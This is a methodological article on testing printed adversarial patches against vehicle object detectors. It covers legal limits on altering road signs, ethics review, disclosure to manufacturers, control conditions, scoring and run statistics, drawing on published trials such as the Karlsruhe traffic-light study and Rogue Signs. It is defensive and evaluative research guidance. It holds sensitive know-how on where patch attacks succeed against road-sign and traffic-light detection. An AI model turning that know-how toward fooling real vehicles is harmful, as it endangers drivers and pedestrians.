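Putting a patch on a road sign in use exposes people who never agreed to take part to danger. Drivers may misread the sign or slow down to look at it. Software in a passing car may react to the patch, and nobody on the team can override that car's brakes. If the team forgets to remove the patch, the danger continues after the trial ends.

Putting a patch on a public road sign is also often a crime. For example, section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code forbids anyone without lawful authority to deface an official traffic control device or attach any material to it, including a removable sticker that leaves no mark. Approval from a university or the car's owner would not help, because neither has authority over the sign.

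A team can avoid the problem by buying a standard sign and putting it up on a closed site. If it needs a particular junction, the road authority has to agree to the change and close the road.

### Official guidance on automated-vehicle trials

The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* states that the UK requires no permit for trials on public roads. A vehicle that does not meet the normal construction rules may still need a special order. The law requires insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver or operator who is ready to take control. In its *Code of Practice* (November 2023), the Department for Transport also expects testing to start on the bench and in simulation, then move to a closed track or private road before it reaches public roads.

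The department also expects a safety case, a documented argument that the trial creates no unreasonable risk. The safety case should describe the activity, the vehicles, the driver's training and who is responsible for what. Organisers should talk to landowners, the police and the road authority early, and agree plans for pausing or ending the trial after an incident. If the trial is not on a public road and the top speed is 15 mph (24 km/h) or less, the person in charge must at least be able to apply an emergency stop.

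Data recorded as the department advises would have answered most of the questions about Mark Rober's painted wall. At least ten times a second, the car should record whether it is in manual or automated mode, its speed, its steering and braking commands, and any action by the safety driver. At 50 km/h, ten records a second means one every 1.4 m. Around an incident, the department suggests 50 records a second, from 30 seconds before to 15 seconds after.

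The government updated the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety-driver requirements, according to the change record for the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). A team should therefore check the current text for the driver rules. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026), the code still requires a safety driver at all times, while a separate pilot scheme covers commercial services without one.

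*Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, covers test-driver training and the road testing of prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving while it is engaged. It is written for tests with a test driver in the vehicle and does not cover remote driving or production vehicles.

California has more demanding rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles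 and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must also submit a structured safety case. When public safety requires it, the DMV can limit a manufacturer's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate.

An independent team is most likely to test patches on private land, using a production car with driver assistance, and none of this guidance fits that trial well. The British code was not written for driver assistance or private tracks, although the department encourages teams doing such trials to consider it. J3018 covers prototypes, and California's rules apply to manufacturers of autonomous vehicles. The team can adopt the safety case, driver training and data recording, but it has to add its own rules for misleading signs and printed patches.

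### Ethics review

A university ethics board may decide that a trial with a car and a sign needs no review because it involves no human subjects. *The Menlo Report* (2012), a framework for computer and security research written with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, starts more broadly, with whether the research could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects. In a patch trial, the people who could be harmed include the safety driver, the marshals and any motorist who later comes across a lost printed patch.

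The report sets out four principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent from participants and consideration for others affected by the trial. A safety driver should therefore know what the patch might do and be free to refuse. If the team also measures the driver's reaction time, the driver becomes a research subject. Beneficence means reducing probable harms and weighing those that remain against the benefits, which counts against using a moving car when a photograph would do. Justice concerns who bears the burden, so the riskiest job shouldn't fall to the student least able to refuse it. Respect for law and public interest covers legal checks, openness about methods and accountability.

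Tests on people have often fallen short of this. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on patches, hats, clothing and glasses meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. None discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. Some of those researchers may have obtained approval without mentioning it, or tested only on themselves. The review left out stop-sign studies, so it is not evidence about road trials in general. It is most relevant to teams that want to film pedestrians in patterned clothing. Those pedestrians need to give consent and should never stand in front of a moving test car. Trials in clinics need further safeguards for patients.

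The main academic security conferences also assess ethics, and their current calls for papers differ. The table compares the calls from USENIX, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and the NDSS Symposium.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Other points for a patch team |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged, no longer mandatory | Reviewers assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds |
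| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required when registering a paper | Authors must disclose vulnerabilities no later than the rebuttal deadline, and discuss how others could misuse a new attack |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises ethical concerns | Approval by an institution is neither strictly necessary nor always enough |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Authors should report a potentially high-impact vulnerability, or at least discuss their plan for doing so |

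Conference ethics rules change often. For 2026, USENIX Security required every submission to include an ethics analysis based on the people affected, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) describes. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from four conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. When USENIX Security first made ethics sections mandatory, for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation encourages researchers to merely comply, for example by having a language model write the section.

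Conference reviewers also read the paper after the cars have run, which is too late to prevent an accident. The team should write its ethics analysis alongside the hazard analysis and show both to the ethics board and the site owner before booking the track.

### Limits of legal protection for researchers

Good intentions may not protect a researcher from prosecution. In the UK, the main concern is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access to computers an offence. Showing a printed pattern to a car the team owns probably doesn't involve such access, but copying the detector's files from the car's computer or collecting its logs through the manufacturer's servers might. A team planning a white-box test on a commercial car should get legal advice first.

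The UK government has promised to change the Computer Misuse Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and comply with certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). By May 2026 the government had included reform of the Act in its National Security Bill, Computer Weekly reported. Researchers had hoped for a general defence for good-faith work, but Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, called the proposal "much narrower" in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform limited protections*.

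Even a broad defence to computer offences would not permit anyone to alter a road sign, trespass or drive dangerously, and it might not stop a manufacturer from suing over a breach of its software licence. Organisers who follow the British trialling code can still be held liable, and ignoring the code may count against them in court. Written permission and a closed site therefore protect organisers better than claiming afterwards that they acted in good faith.

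### Telling the manufacturer

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it and giving them time to respond before publication. The IEEE symposium's organisers expect this to help protect users in nearly every case. The researchers who ran the rooftop trial of commercial cars also reported their findings to the manufacturers.

A useful report identifies the vehicle, camera hardware and software version, and includes the driving logs, videos and matched benign runs. The team should send the pattern separately, over a secure channel, to a named person.

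Fixing a vision model usually takes longer than correcting a line of code. The manufacturer may have to retrain the model, repeat its safety tests and persuade owners to install the update. If the detector came from a supplier, other carmakers that use it may have the same weakness and need a warning. If the detector is open source, there may be no one who can reach all its users.

The fix may also be too narrow. A manufacturer could train its model to ignore the reported pattern but leave it vulnerable to others, so the two sides should agree on a retest with patches the manufacturer has not seen. They should also agree on a publication date, because if the team promises to wait indefinitely, the manufacturer can decide when drivers find out. If the weakness puts people in immediate danger, the team should tell the safety regulator as well.

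### The dispute over publishing patterns and code

Researchers who favour publishing everything point out that others cannot check a result they cannot repeat. Lian and colleagues' work supports this, since they found that attacks performed differently than the original papers reported. Shared patches also help defenders. Pintor and colleagues, for example, tested 127 classifiers with the same ten patches. Publication puts pressure on manufacturers too, since a company can more easily dismiss a failure that only one team has seen.

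The argument against publishing a printable patch file is that it lets someone with no technical skill repeat the attack. The Menlo Report warns that details of a vulnerability can become a blueprint for widespread harm. Cars may also stay vulnerable for years after the manufacturer has produced a fix, especially if a garage has to install it.

The stronger argument for openness is that most patches are hard to reuse with a different detector or camera, or from farther away. Supporters can also argue that a vandal already has easier options, such as putting a bag over the sign. That argument is weaker because drivers will notice a bag and can report it or slow down, but they may take a patch for a harmless sticker.

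The danger added by publishing an adversarial pattern depends largely on whether it works on a product in use. If it works only on a freely available research detector, the case for publishing is strong. If it reliably makes a car on the market miss stop signs, a printable file would help an attacker more than it would help most readers, who can judge the result from the run counts and logs.

Researchers can also publish their evidence without releasing the patch's pattern. A useful check does not always require a new print. In 2017 Lu and colleagues challenged the stop-sign attack by running detectors on pictures and videos from Eykholt's group. A team could release its scoring code, its benign videos and the result of every run, and blur the patch in the remaining footage. Outsiders could then check the counting but not confirm that the pattern works.

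Confidential review fills part of that gap. USENIX and ACM CCS let only the assigned reviewers see unpublished material. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep material private after publication, and ACM CCS encourages partial or redacted versions when authors can't share everything. However, reviewers rarely have a test track. An independent laboratory that prints the patch under the original team's controls would be a stronger check, but it would cost much more.

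Giving the files only to verified researchers, as *MAGIC* describes, lets more people repeat the work. But someone has to judge each request, and one careless recipient can undo the restriction by sharing the files.

The remaining option is to delay publication. USENIX normally publishes papers from its first 2027 cycle after the final versions are due on 14 January, but authors can ask it to hold a paper until the symposium opens on 11 August. This gives a manufacturer almost seven more months, which may be enough to update cars over the air but not those that need a workshop visit.

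## Running a printed-patch trial

The trial can begin once the site is closed and the prints are numbered. If the detector misses the patched sign, the pattern could have caused the miss, but so could the light, the paper, the camera or a software update. The team spends most of the day ruling out these other causes.

The stop-sign claim again serves as the example, with a person driving at 30 km/h and the same 40 m deadline for the detector.

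### Before the patch goes up

The day starts with about five runs at the bare sign. If the detector misses it, the team should find out why before continuing. The cause may be as simple as an out-of-focus lens.

Skipping this step can make a patch look more effective than it is. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested printed patches on household objects in a room with adjustable lighting. Without a patch, the detector's average confidence was only 0.14 for a vase, compared with at least 0.67 for the other six objects. A patch lowered the vase's score to zero, but the score was already low. The researchers left the vase out of their further tests.

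Next, the team compares the print with a reference copy that it has already tested and kept out of the light. It measures the width, looks for creases and gloss, and photographs both copies beside the same colour chart with the trial camera. The team is looking for differences between the two prints, which might come from a new ink cartridge or from fading in the sun. Some difference from the image file is normal. Schack and colleagues' camera recorded weaker colours and softer edges than the file contained. Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could reproduce by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours.

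The team should also check that the print can fool the detector at all, or it won't be able to explain a failure later. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep and several printed patches from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (120 m) up. They found no frame in which a patch worked.

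Three checks helped narrow down the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A photograph of a white wall produced none, so the detector was not reporting false objects everywhere. A patch digitally pasted into a desert image also worked, so the desert background did not block the effect. Distance and light remained as likely causes. In another digital test, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect, which supports distance as the explanation.

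Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such patches do not seriously threaten detectors that work on aerial images. Their checks make this negative result far more useful than a failed patch alone, but it covers only the patches they made. One of their four detectors scored zero on unaltered aerial images, so no patch could have lowered its score.

The last step before running the controls is to fix and log the settings. The log should include the software version, detection threshold, image resolution, focus and white balance, as well as a checksum of the model file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). If the car can update itself, the team should block updates until the trial ends.

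Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure time so that a brighter room gave a brighter image. This makes the effect of light easier to isolate, but a production camera adjusts its exposure automatically, and a large white sheet on the sign may make it darken the whole picture. A team testing a production system should therefore leave automatic exposure on and record its values for every frame. Schack and colleagues also repeated their brightness and colour tests with a second camera to check that the results did not depend on the first.

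Testers can check the distance log against the images. Shrestha and colleagues calculated the camera's altitude from the known size of an object in the picture, and testers on a track can calculate distance in a similar way with the earlier formula for width in pixels. If the sign is 50 pixels wide, which corresponds to 30 m in the earlier example, but the logged distance is 40 m, someone has moved the sign, misread a marker or changed how the software crops the image.

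### What each control rules out

Some of a patch's effect can come from covering part of the sign. In the QCar trial, this caused most of the drop at the closest range. Runs with the bare sign can't show how large this effect is, so the team also tests other sheets of the same size in the same place.

| Sheet on the sign | What it shares with the patch | What the team can rule out if the detector still finds the sign |
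|---|---|---|
| Blank sheet | Size, position and paper | That covering this part of the sign is enough to hide it |
| Random pattern | Also a busy, colourful surface | That any busy pattern would work |
| Piece of an ordinary poster | Also shapes and objects that people recognise | That any picture stuck there would work |
| The patch upside down | Also the same ink, colours and detail | That the colours or overall brightness are enough |

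Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) used most of these controls in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a study of patches meant to hide people from detectors. They first pasted the patterns into stored images. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

| Pasted over the person | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
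| Nothing | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Random pattern | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Part of a painting by Seurat | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Patch made for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 21.5 |

The plain grey control produced more than half of the patch's effect on Faster R-CNN and about 30% of its effect on YOLOv2. The random pattern had less effect than the grey control, and the painting had the largest effect of the three controls on YOLOv2, so a team that used only a random pattern would have overestimated how much the adversarial pattern contributed.

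Wu and colleagues then printed ten patterns as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, from two distances and at two heights. They took 630 photographs, including some without a poster. The printed patches worked less well than the pasted ones but still beat the controls, which included a white sheet, the painting and the best digital patch held upside down. The upside-down patch did poorly, which suggests that the effect depended on how the pattern was arranged. If it had done well, the result would have been harder to interpret, because some patches keep working when turned.

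Controls matter less when the intended error is very specific. For *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), researchers drove two remote-controlled toy cars towards a camera with a printed patch meant to make the detector give them a particular wrong label. The patch succeeded in 95.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a random pattern of the same size and shape. Covering part of a car can easily hide it from a detector, but is unlikely to make the detector label it as one chosen object. Controls matter much more for an attack meant to hide a stop sign. In Shrestha and colleagues' aerial simulations, most of the raw success against detectors came from simply putting an object on the vehicle. After they subtracted the effect of a control of equal size, the attack's success rate did not exceed 2.6% against any detector.

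The random pattern should have blocks about as coarse as the patch's details. Very fine noise blends into an even grey at a distance, so the control would look much like another blank sheet.

Suppose the detector gets ten runs in each condition and fails in none with the bare sign, three with the white sheet, three with the random pattern, four with the poster and nine with the patch. The attack gain is 90 percentage points, but the white sheet alone produces 30 of them. A manufacturer that trains its detector on partly covered signs might remove those 30 points without making it more resistant to adversarial patterns.

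### Order, repeats and the return to the bare sign

If the team makes all its bare-sign runs in the morning and all its patch runs in the afternoon, it could mistake the effect of a lower sun for an effect of the patch. To avoid this, it can divide the runs into blocks, each with one run for each of the five conditions (bare sign, white sheet, random pattern, poster and patch), in an order drawn at random before the day begins. Slow changes in the light then affect all five conditions about equally.

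Ten such blocks make 50 runs. Five more bare-sign runs at the start and five at the end bring the total to 60. At three minutes per run, plus two minutes to change each sheet, the programme takes a little under five hours. Ten runs per condition can reveal a large effect, but estimating a failure rate precisely takes many more.

The driver can see which sheet is on the sign and may slow down without meaning to, so cruise control helps keep the speed the same. A script with fixed rules should score the runs, so that nobody who has seen which sheet was up has to decide whether a brief detection counts.

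RepeRuns need to vary the conditions that a single run holds constant. *AdvScene* notes that each real photograph records only one camera position, distance, background and lighting condition. A trial with many images can still contain few repeats. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes 540 phone images of 30 printed patches, taken at five light levels, three distances and various angles. The patches, light levels and distances alone make 450 combinations, so each combination had an average of only 1.2 images, even before separating them by angle.

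For *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), researchers took 1,960 photographs of people holding printed patches and 1,960 without patches, in 14 indoor and outdoor situations. Taking equal numbers with and without patches in similar places is good practice for matched benign runs. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of holding a sheet of paper, because the people in the second set weren't holding one.

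Testing with a second print and on a second day is more useful than doing another few runs in the same hour. If the only print is faulty, every run will give the same wrong result.

The team ends the day with the last five runs at the bare sign, which check for drift as in the lighting tests. If the results differ from the morning's, the team can use the bare-sign runs in each block to find when the change began. They should also inspect the sign, since adhesive may have left a mark or the post may have tilted.

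### A laboratory protocol with a screen

A laboratory allows much tighter control than a track. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) set up a protocol for testing patches meant to hide people. They placed life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed the patches on a flat screen in front of the cut-outs. This setup keeps each figure's pose and clothing constant and shows every patch in the same place, at the same size and angle.

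They filmed each cut-out from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. They took the detector's highest detection score in every frame and averaged the scores for each patch. They did the same for a black screen, random noise and a patch made with an established method. They included the established patch to check whether their new patches improved on older work, since a comparison with the black screen alone would show only that the new patches had some effect.

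The new patches lowered the score more than the comparison patch at most distances and angles. The patches' effect generally weakened with distance, but with large spikes that Bagley and colleagues think may come from the imaging process or the room's lighting. The detector's confidence in the cut-outs also fell at longer range when there was no patch, so a low score at 9 m means little without the matching no-patch baseline.

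The trial did not test printing because the patches appeared on a screen. A screen produces its own light, so the patch stays bright in a dim room, and its colours do not depend on ink or paper. The protocol works well for ranking patches before a team prints the best few, but it can't show whether those few will still work after printing or in direct sun. The black screen was also just one kind of blank control, and white and black squares had different effects in the QCar trial.

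The screen would make randomising easy too, since software could shuffle the patches between frames without anyone touching the set-up.

### The Karlsruhe traffic-light trial

*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patches on a complete driving system. The team used a research car based on an Audi Q5, which drove itself in a restricted area of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They tried to make the car read a red traffic light as green by placing a printed patch near the light. The test assumed a strong attacker, since the team had full knowledge of the detector and had computed the patches using pictures of three traffic lights at the site.

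They had first tried a single detector on a mobile roadworks traffic light, photographed from 2 to 10 m. The light looked much larger in these photos than the lights in the detector's training images, and the detector found it reliably only from more than 6 m away. A miss at 3 m was therefore weak evidence of an attack. One patch made the detector report a red light as green when pasted into images, but the printed version only made it miss the red light. A tester who counted every error as a successful attack would have overlooked this difference.

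The car's traffic-light software was harder to fool than one detector. Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025), in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, describe how it works:

1. Two copies of the detector run at once. One always uses a camera with a medium field of view. The other uses a telephoto camera until the car is within 10 m of the junction, then switches to a wide-angle camera.
2. The software compares each detection with a detailed map. It accepts the detection only if the line of sight passes within 2 m of a mapped traffic light.
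3. It stores the last nine detections of each light and gives more weight to recent and confident ones. A change of colour usually takes three to five detections, and the whole process takes 184 milliseconds on average.
4. If several lights control the same movement, the one with the most confident result decides. If the state is unknown, the car treats it as red.

These steps blocked several kinds of attack. If the patch hid the light, the car treated the light as red. If the patch caused the software to detect a light in the wrong place, the software discarded it. Where several lights applied to the car's lane, attacking one failed because an unaffected light overruled it. The attack could succeed only at a junction with a single light, if the detector reported green in frame after frame.

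There, the result depended on the weather and the distance.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clear, bright sky | The patch slightly lowered the software's confidence, but the state did not change |
| Overcast sky | The state sometimes changed from red to green |
| Medium distance, when the attack worked | The car kept its speed and did not brake for the red light |
| Under 7 m | The correct state sometimes returned, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard |
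| Under 2 m | The correct state always returned, but the car stopped beyond the line |

Pavlitska and colleagues don't explain why the sky affected their results. Strong sun may have washed out the print, as overexposure did to one of Schack and colleagues' patches. But the direction of the sun or the camera's exposure can also differ between a clear and an overcast session, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe the light only in words. Lux readings and camera logs would have helped to separate these causes.

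The distances are also hard to reconcile. The team writes that the car was between 1 and 7 m from the light during the evaluation, yet it reports reliable changes to green at "medium distances" and a different behaviour below 7 m. Either some of the driving took place farther away, or one of the figures is wrong. The distance matters for safety because a car with half a second's delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s² can stop within 7 m only from about 18 km/h or less. Without the car's speed and the distance at which the light first appeared green, a reader can't tell how much braking distance the car lost because of the patch.

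The paper does not report the number of runs or describe any matched runs with a bare light or a blank sheet. The nearest substitute is an earlier 230-minute drive through Karlsruhe. Polley and colleagues report that the safety driver never had to overrule the traffic-light software during that drive. In the ten minutes they checked frame by frame, the software gave the right state 99.33% of the time within 120 m.

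However, that drive may have used a different detector. Polley and colleagues trained theirs on an older German dataset and their own new one, while the patch trial used a detector trained only on the older set. On the new dataset's test images, the same type of detector scored 0.53 after training on the older set and 0.70 after training on both. Polley and colleagues also found that models trained on older datasets did much worse with wide-angle cameras, and the car switches to its wide-angle camera within 10 m of the light. Some of the flickering below 7 m might therefore have occurred without the patch. A few runs with no patch on the light would have shown whether it did.

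Still, the main finding is probably sound. The team chose its detector because it had done well in earlier road tests, and a car that often mistook red for green without a patch would be very unlikely to have passed them. The trial is good evidence that a printed patch can sometimes defeat a system with a map, several cameras and smoothing over time, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Common faults and their signs

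Most faults leave traces in the records, provided the team knows where to look.

| Fault | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting light | Lux readings rise or fall steadily, and late bare-sign runs differ from early ones | Compare runs within each block, and repeat the blocks with the largest change |
| Shift in print colour | The print no longer matches the reference beside the colour chart, or two prints of one file give different results | Replace the print and repeat the runs since the last good check |
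| Changed software | The version or checksum differs, or a stored video gives different detections than it did that morning | Treat the later runs as a test of another system |
| Failing benign condition | The detector misses the bare sign | Report this as a failure under ordinary variation, and don't credit it to the patch |
| Selected clips | The log lists more runs than the results, or file numbers are missing | Publish the outcome of every run, including interrupted ones |

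Changes in lighting during a trial can raise or lower the detector's confidence. With Schack and colleagues' patches, raising the light from 10 to 25 lux lowered the detector's average confidence in a picture of a person from 0.40 to 0.17, but raised its confidence in a tennis racket from 0.06 to 0.60. If the room brightened during the session, a team that tested only the racket might conclude that its patch had stopped working, while a team that tested only the person might think its patch had improved.

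A software change is easy to miss because the car may look and drive exactly as before. The simplest test is to save a one-minute recording from the camera and run it through the detector at the start and end of each day. The images are identical each time, so a clear difference in the detections means the software or its settings have changed.

A defence can also cause errors when no patch is present. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes a program that finds patches and removes them from the image before detection. It did well on stored images, but with printed patches it often mistook people for patches and caused new errors. Runs without a patch would show how often such a program removes something the car needs to detect.

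Selecting clips is harder to detect, because a video of a successful attack looks the same whether it was one of two attempts or one of two hundred. Bagley and colleagues criticise earlier work for presenting isolated successes that hide a patch's limits. But when they physically tested their own patches on detectors the patches weren't made for, they wrote only that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Those figures would have helped anyone assessing an attacker who lacks access to the detector.

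An honest operator can still select runs, for example by restarting the camera after one that "didn't look right", or by adjusting the patch until it works and counting only from then on. The team can prevent this by recording continuously and numbering every run before the car moves. At the end of each day, before anyone watches the footage, the team should send a copy of the log to someone outside it.

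## Scoring the results and counting the uncertainty

After a trial, the team has to summarize its log and video in a few numbers, and different teams choose different ones. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) covers methods for hiding people from detectors. Some researchers scored these methods by the fall in precision, others by the fall in recall or by the share of frames in which the attack worked. These scores measure different things, so a reader can't use them to rank the attacks.

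### What each score measures

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often does the intended error occur with the patch in place? |
| Attack gain | How much does the patch add to the failures that occur anyway? |
| Average precision | How well does the detector find and label objects across a set of images? |
| Confidence loss | How far does the patch lower the detector's score for the object? |
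| Duration of continuous failure | How long does the detector go without finding the object? |

Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in 60 of 100 trials with a patch and in 45 of 100 without it. The attack success rate is 60%, but the attack gain is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points.

Average precision combines precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the tester tries every threshold, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. This makes it easier to compare detectors with different default thresholds. But a car uses only one threshold, so average precision can fall without the car missing any more signs.

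Confidence loss has a similar weakness. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still reports the sign if its confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.50, but misses it if confidence drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Confidence loss is most useful in early trials, where it can reveal a weak effect before the patch causes any misses.

The length of a gap in detection matters because tracking software can bridge a short one. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied a tracker that drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. They found that an attack that only erases the object would have to work in at least 98% of frames. If misses were independent, an attack that worked in 90% of frames would fool any given 60 frames in a row only about twice in a thousand tries. Real misses tend to cluster, so the tester should measure the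 longest gap directly. Even a short gap can be unsafe, since in tests on recorded video Jia and colleagues misled the tracker within two or three frames by shifting the object's box instead of only erasing it.

The position of a gap in detection matters too. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) proposes recording when the first failure occurs and what share of the frames fail, using only frames that the model handled correctly without the attack. A road test also needs the distance at which each gap starts and ends. At 30 km/h, a two-second gap covers about 17 m. The stop-sign claim sets a detection deadline of 40 m, so a gap from 70 m to 53 m does no harm if the detector then finds the sign in time, but a gap from 55 m to 38 m can make it miss the deadline.

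### Reporting by distance and light level

The 15-point gain could come from very different results. In this invented breakdown, the team ran 25 trials with the patch and 25 without it in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Missed, bare sign | Missed, patch | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 10 m | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 48 points |
| Day, 30 m | 5 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 8 points |
| Dusk, 10 m | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 4 points |
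| Dusk, 30 m | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 points |
| All trials | 45 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 15 points |

None of the four conditions has a gain close to the 15-point average in the bottom row. A reader who saw only that row would not know that the detector is seriously vulnerable to the patch at close range by day, or that it never finds the sign at 30 m at dusk. The average also depends on the mix of conditions, and would have been 28 points for the same patch and detector if the team had tested only by day.

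Real results vary just as much. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) printed three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and tested them outdoors. The attacks are RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack worked on the detector it targeted.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
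|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

The averages for RP2 and FTE are nine points apart, but the attacks work best at different distances. Within 15 m, FTE worked in about 53% of frames and RP2 in 25%. Beyond 15 m, FTE worked in 42% and RP2 in 88%. A car at 30 km/h has to detect the sign by the time it is about 16 m away, so the farther distances matter more, and RP2 is the greater danger at those distances. The attacks were tested on different versions of YOLO, so some of the difference may come from the detectors.

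Splitting the results by distance and light leaves fewer runs in each group, so the team should set the ranges before testing and keep them few enough that each gets a useful number of runs.

### Why frames from one drive are not independent trials

One drive past a sign can produce several hundred frames, but they provide less evidence than the same number of frames from separate drives. They all show the same print under the same sun through the same windscreen, and each frame is almost a copy of the one before. If a reflection hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next.

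*Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a paper on reconstructing moving scenes, estimated how long image-quality scores stay correlated from frame to frame. The estimate was about 6 frames for one video and 47 for another that changed more slowly. Treating such frames as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. If every run has the same number of frames, a standard formula gives the number of independent trials they are worth:

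effective number = total frames ÷ (1 + (frames per run − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if frames from the same run are no more alike than frames from different runs, and 1 if frames from the same run always give the same result. Ten runs of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5 give as much information as about 20 independent trials. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of the frames, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, compared with 3 if the team wrongly treats the frames as 1,000 independent trials. With a correlation of 1, the frames count as only ten trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same principle to tests of language models, where a group of perfectly correlated answers counts as one observation.

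Large video collections have the same problem. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) used 240,000 frames, but they came from 100 driving videos and copies of those videos with a simulated patch. The test therefore covers at most 100 independent scenes.

The simplest solution is to score each run once, by whether the detector found the sign before the deadline. A team that wants a rate per frame can instead resample whole runs. If there are 30 runs, a computer draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate from all the frames in the runs it drew. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Three runs are too few for this method. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) describes it for trials drawn from 704 videos and, when comparing two conditions, takes both results from the same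 resampled videos. A patch trial can likewise keep the patch run and the bare-sign run from each block together when resampling.

### The Rogue Signs drive-by test

An early road test shows how much a percentage can leave out. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered road signs, company logos and blank circular signs so that a classifier would read them as particular road signs. They printed two samples of each kind as posters 30 inches (76 cm) wide and stuck them on a pole. A car with a camera behind the windscreen drove towards them at about 10 mph, starting around 80 feet (24 m) away. The camera took 30 frames a second, and the software analysed every fifth frame.

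The software first looked for the shape of a sign and then passed what it found to the classifier. For the altered road signs, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 95.74% of the frames in which the software detected a sign. The rate was 56.60% for the logos and 95.24% for the blank signs.

These percentages count only the frames in which the software detected a sign. The introduction to *Rogue Signs* defines the success rate as a share of all frames, but the formula in the paper's full version, *DARTS* (2018), also counts only frames with a detection. The difference can be large. At 10 mph, the approach takes about five and a half seconds, which gives roughly 33 analysed frames. If the software detected the sign in 12 of them and misread it in 11 of those, the attack would succeed in 92% of frames with a detection but only 33% of all frames.

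The score for detected frames shows how often the classifier misreads a sign once the software has found it. It doesn't show how early the software found the sign or for how much of the approach the sign was misread. This formula would be useless for a hiding attack, because it discards the frames in which the attack worked. For each distance range, a tester should report the number of frames analysed, the number in which the software detected the sign and the number in which it misread the sign.

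Sitawarin and colleagues report only percentages, to two decimal places. The smallest frame counts that produce them are 45 of 47, 30 of 53 and 20 of 21. The true counts may be multiples of these, but the frames come from only two samples of each kind and a handful of drives, so the results are far less precise than two decimal places suggest.

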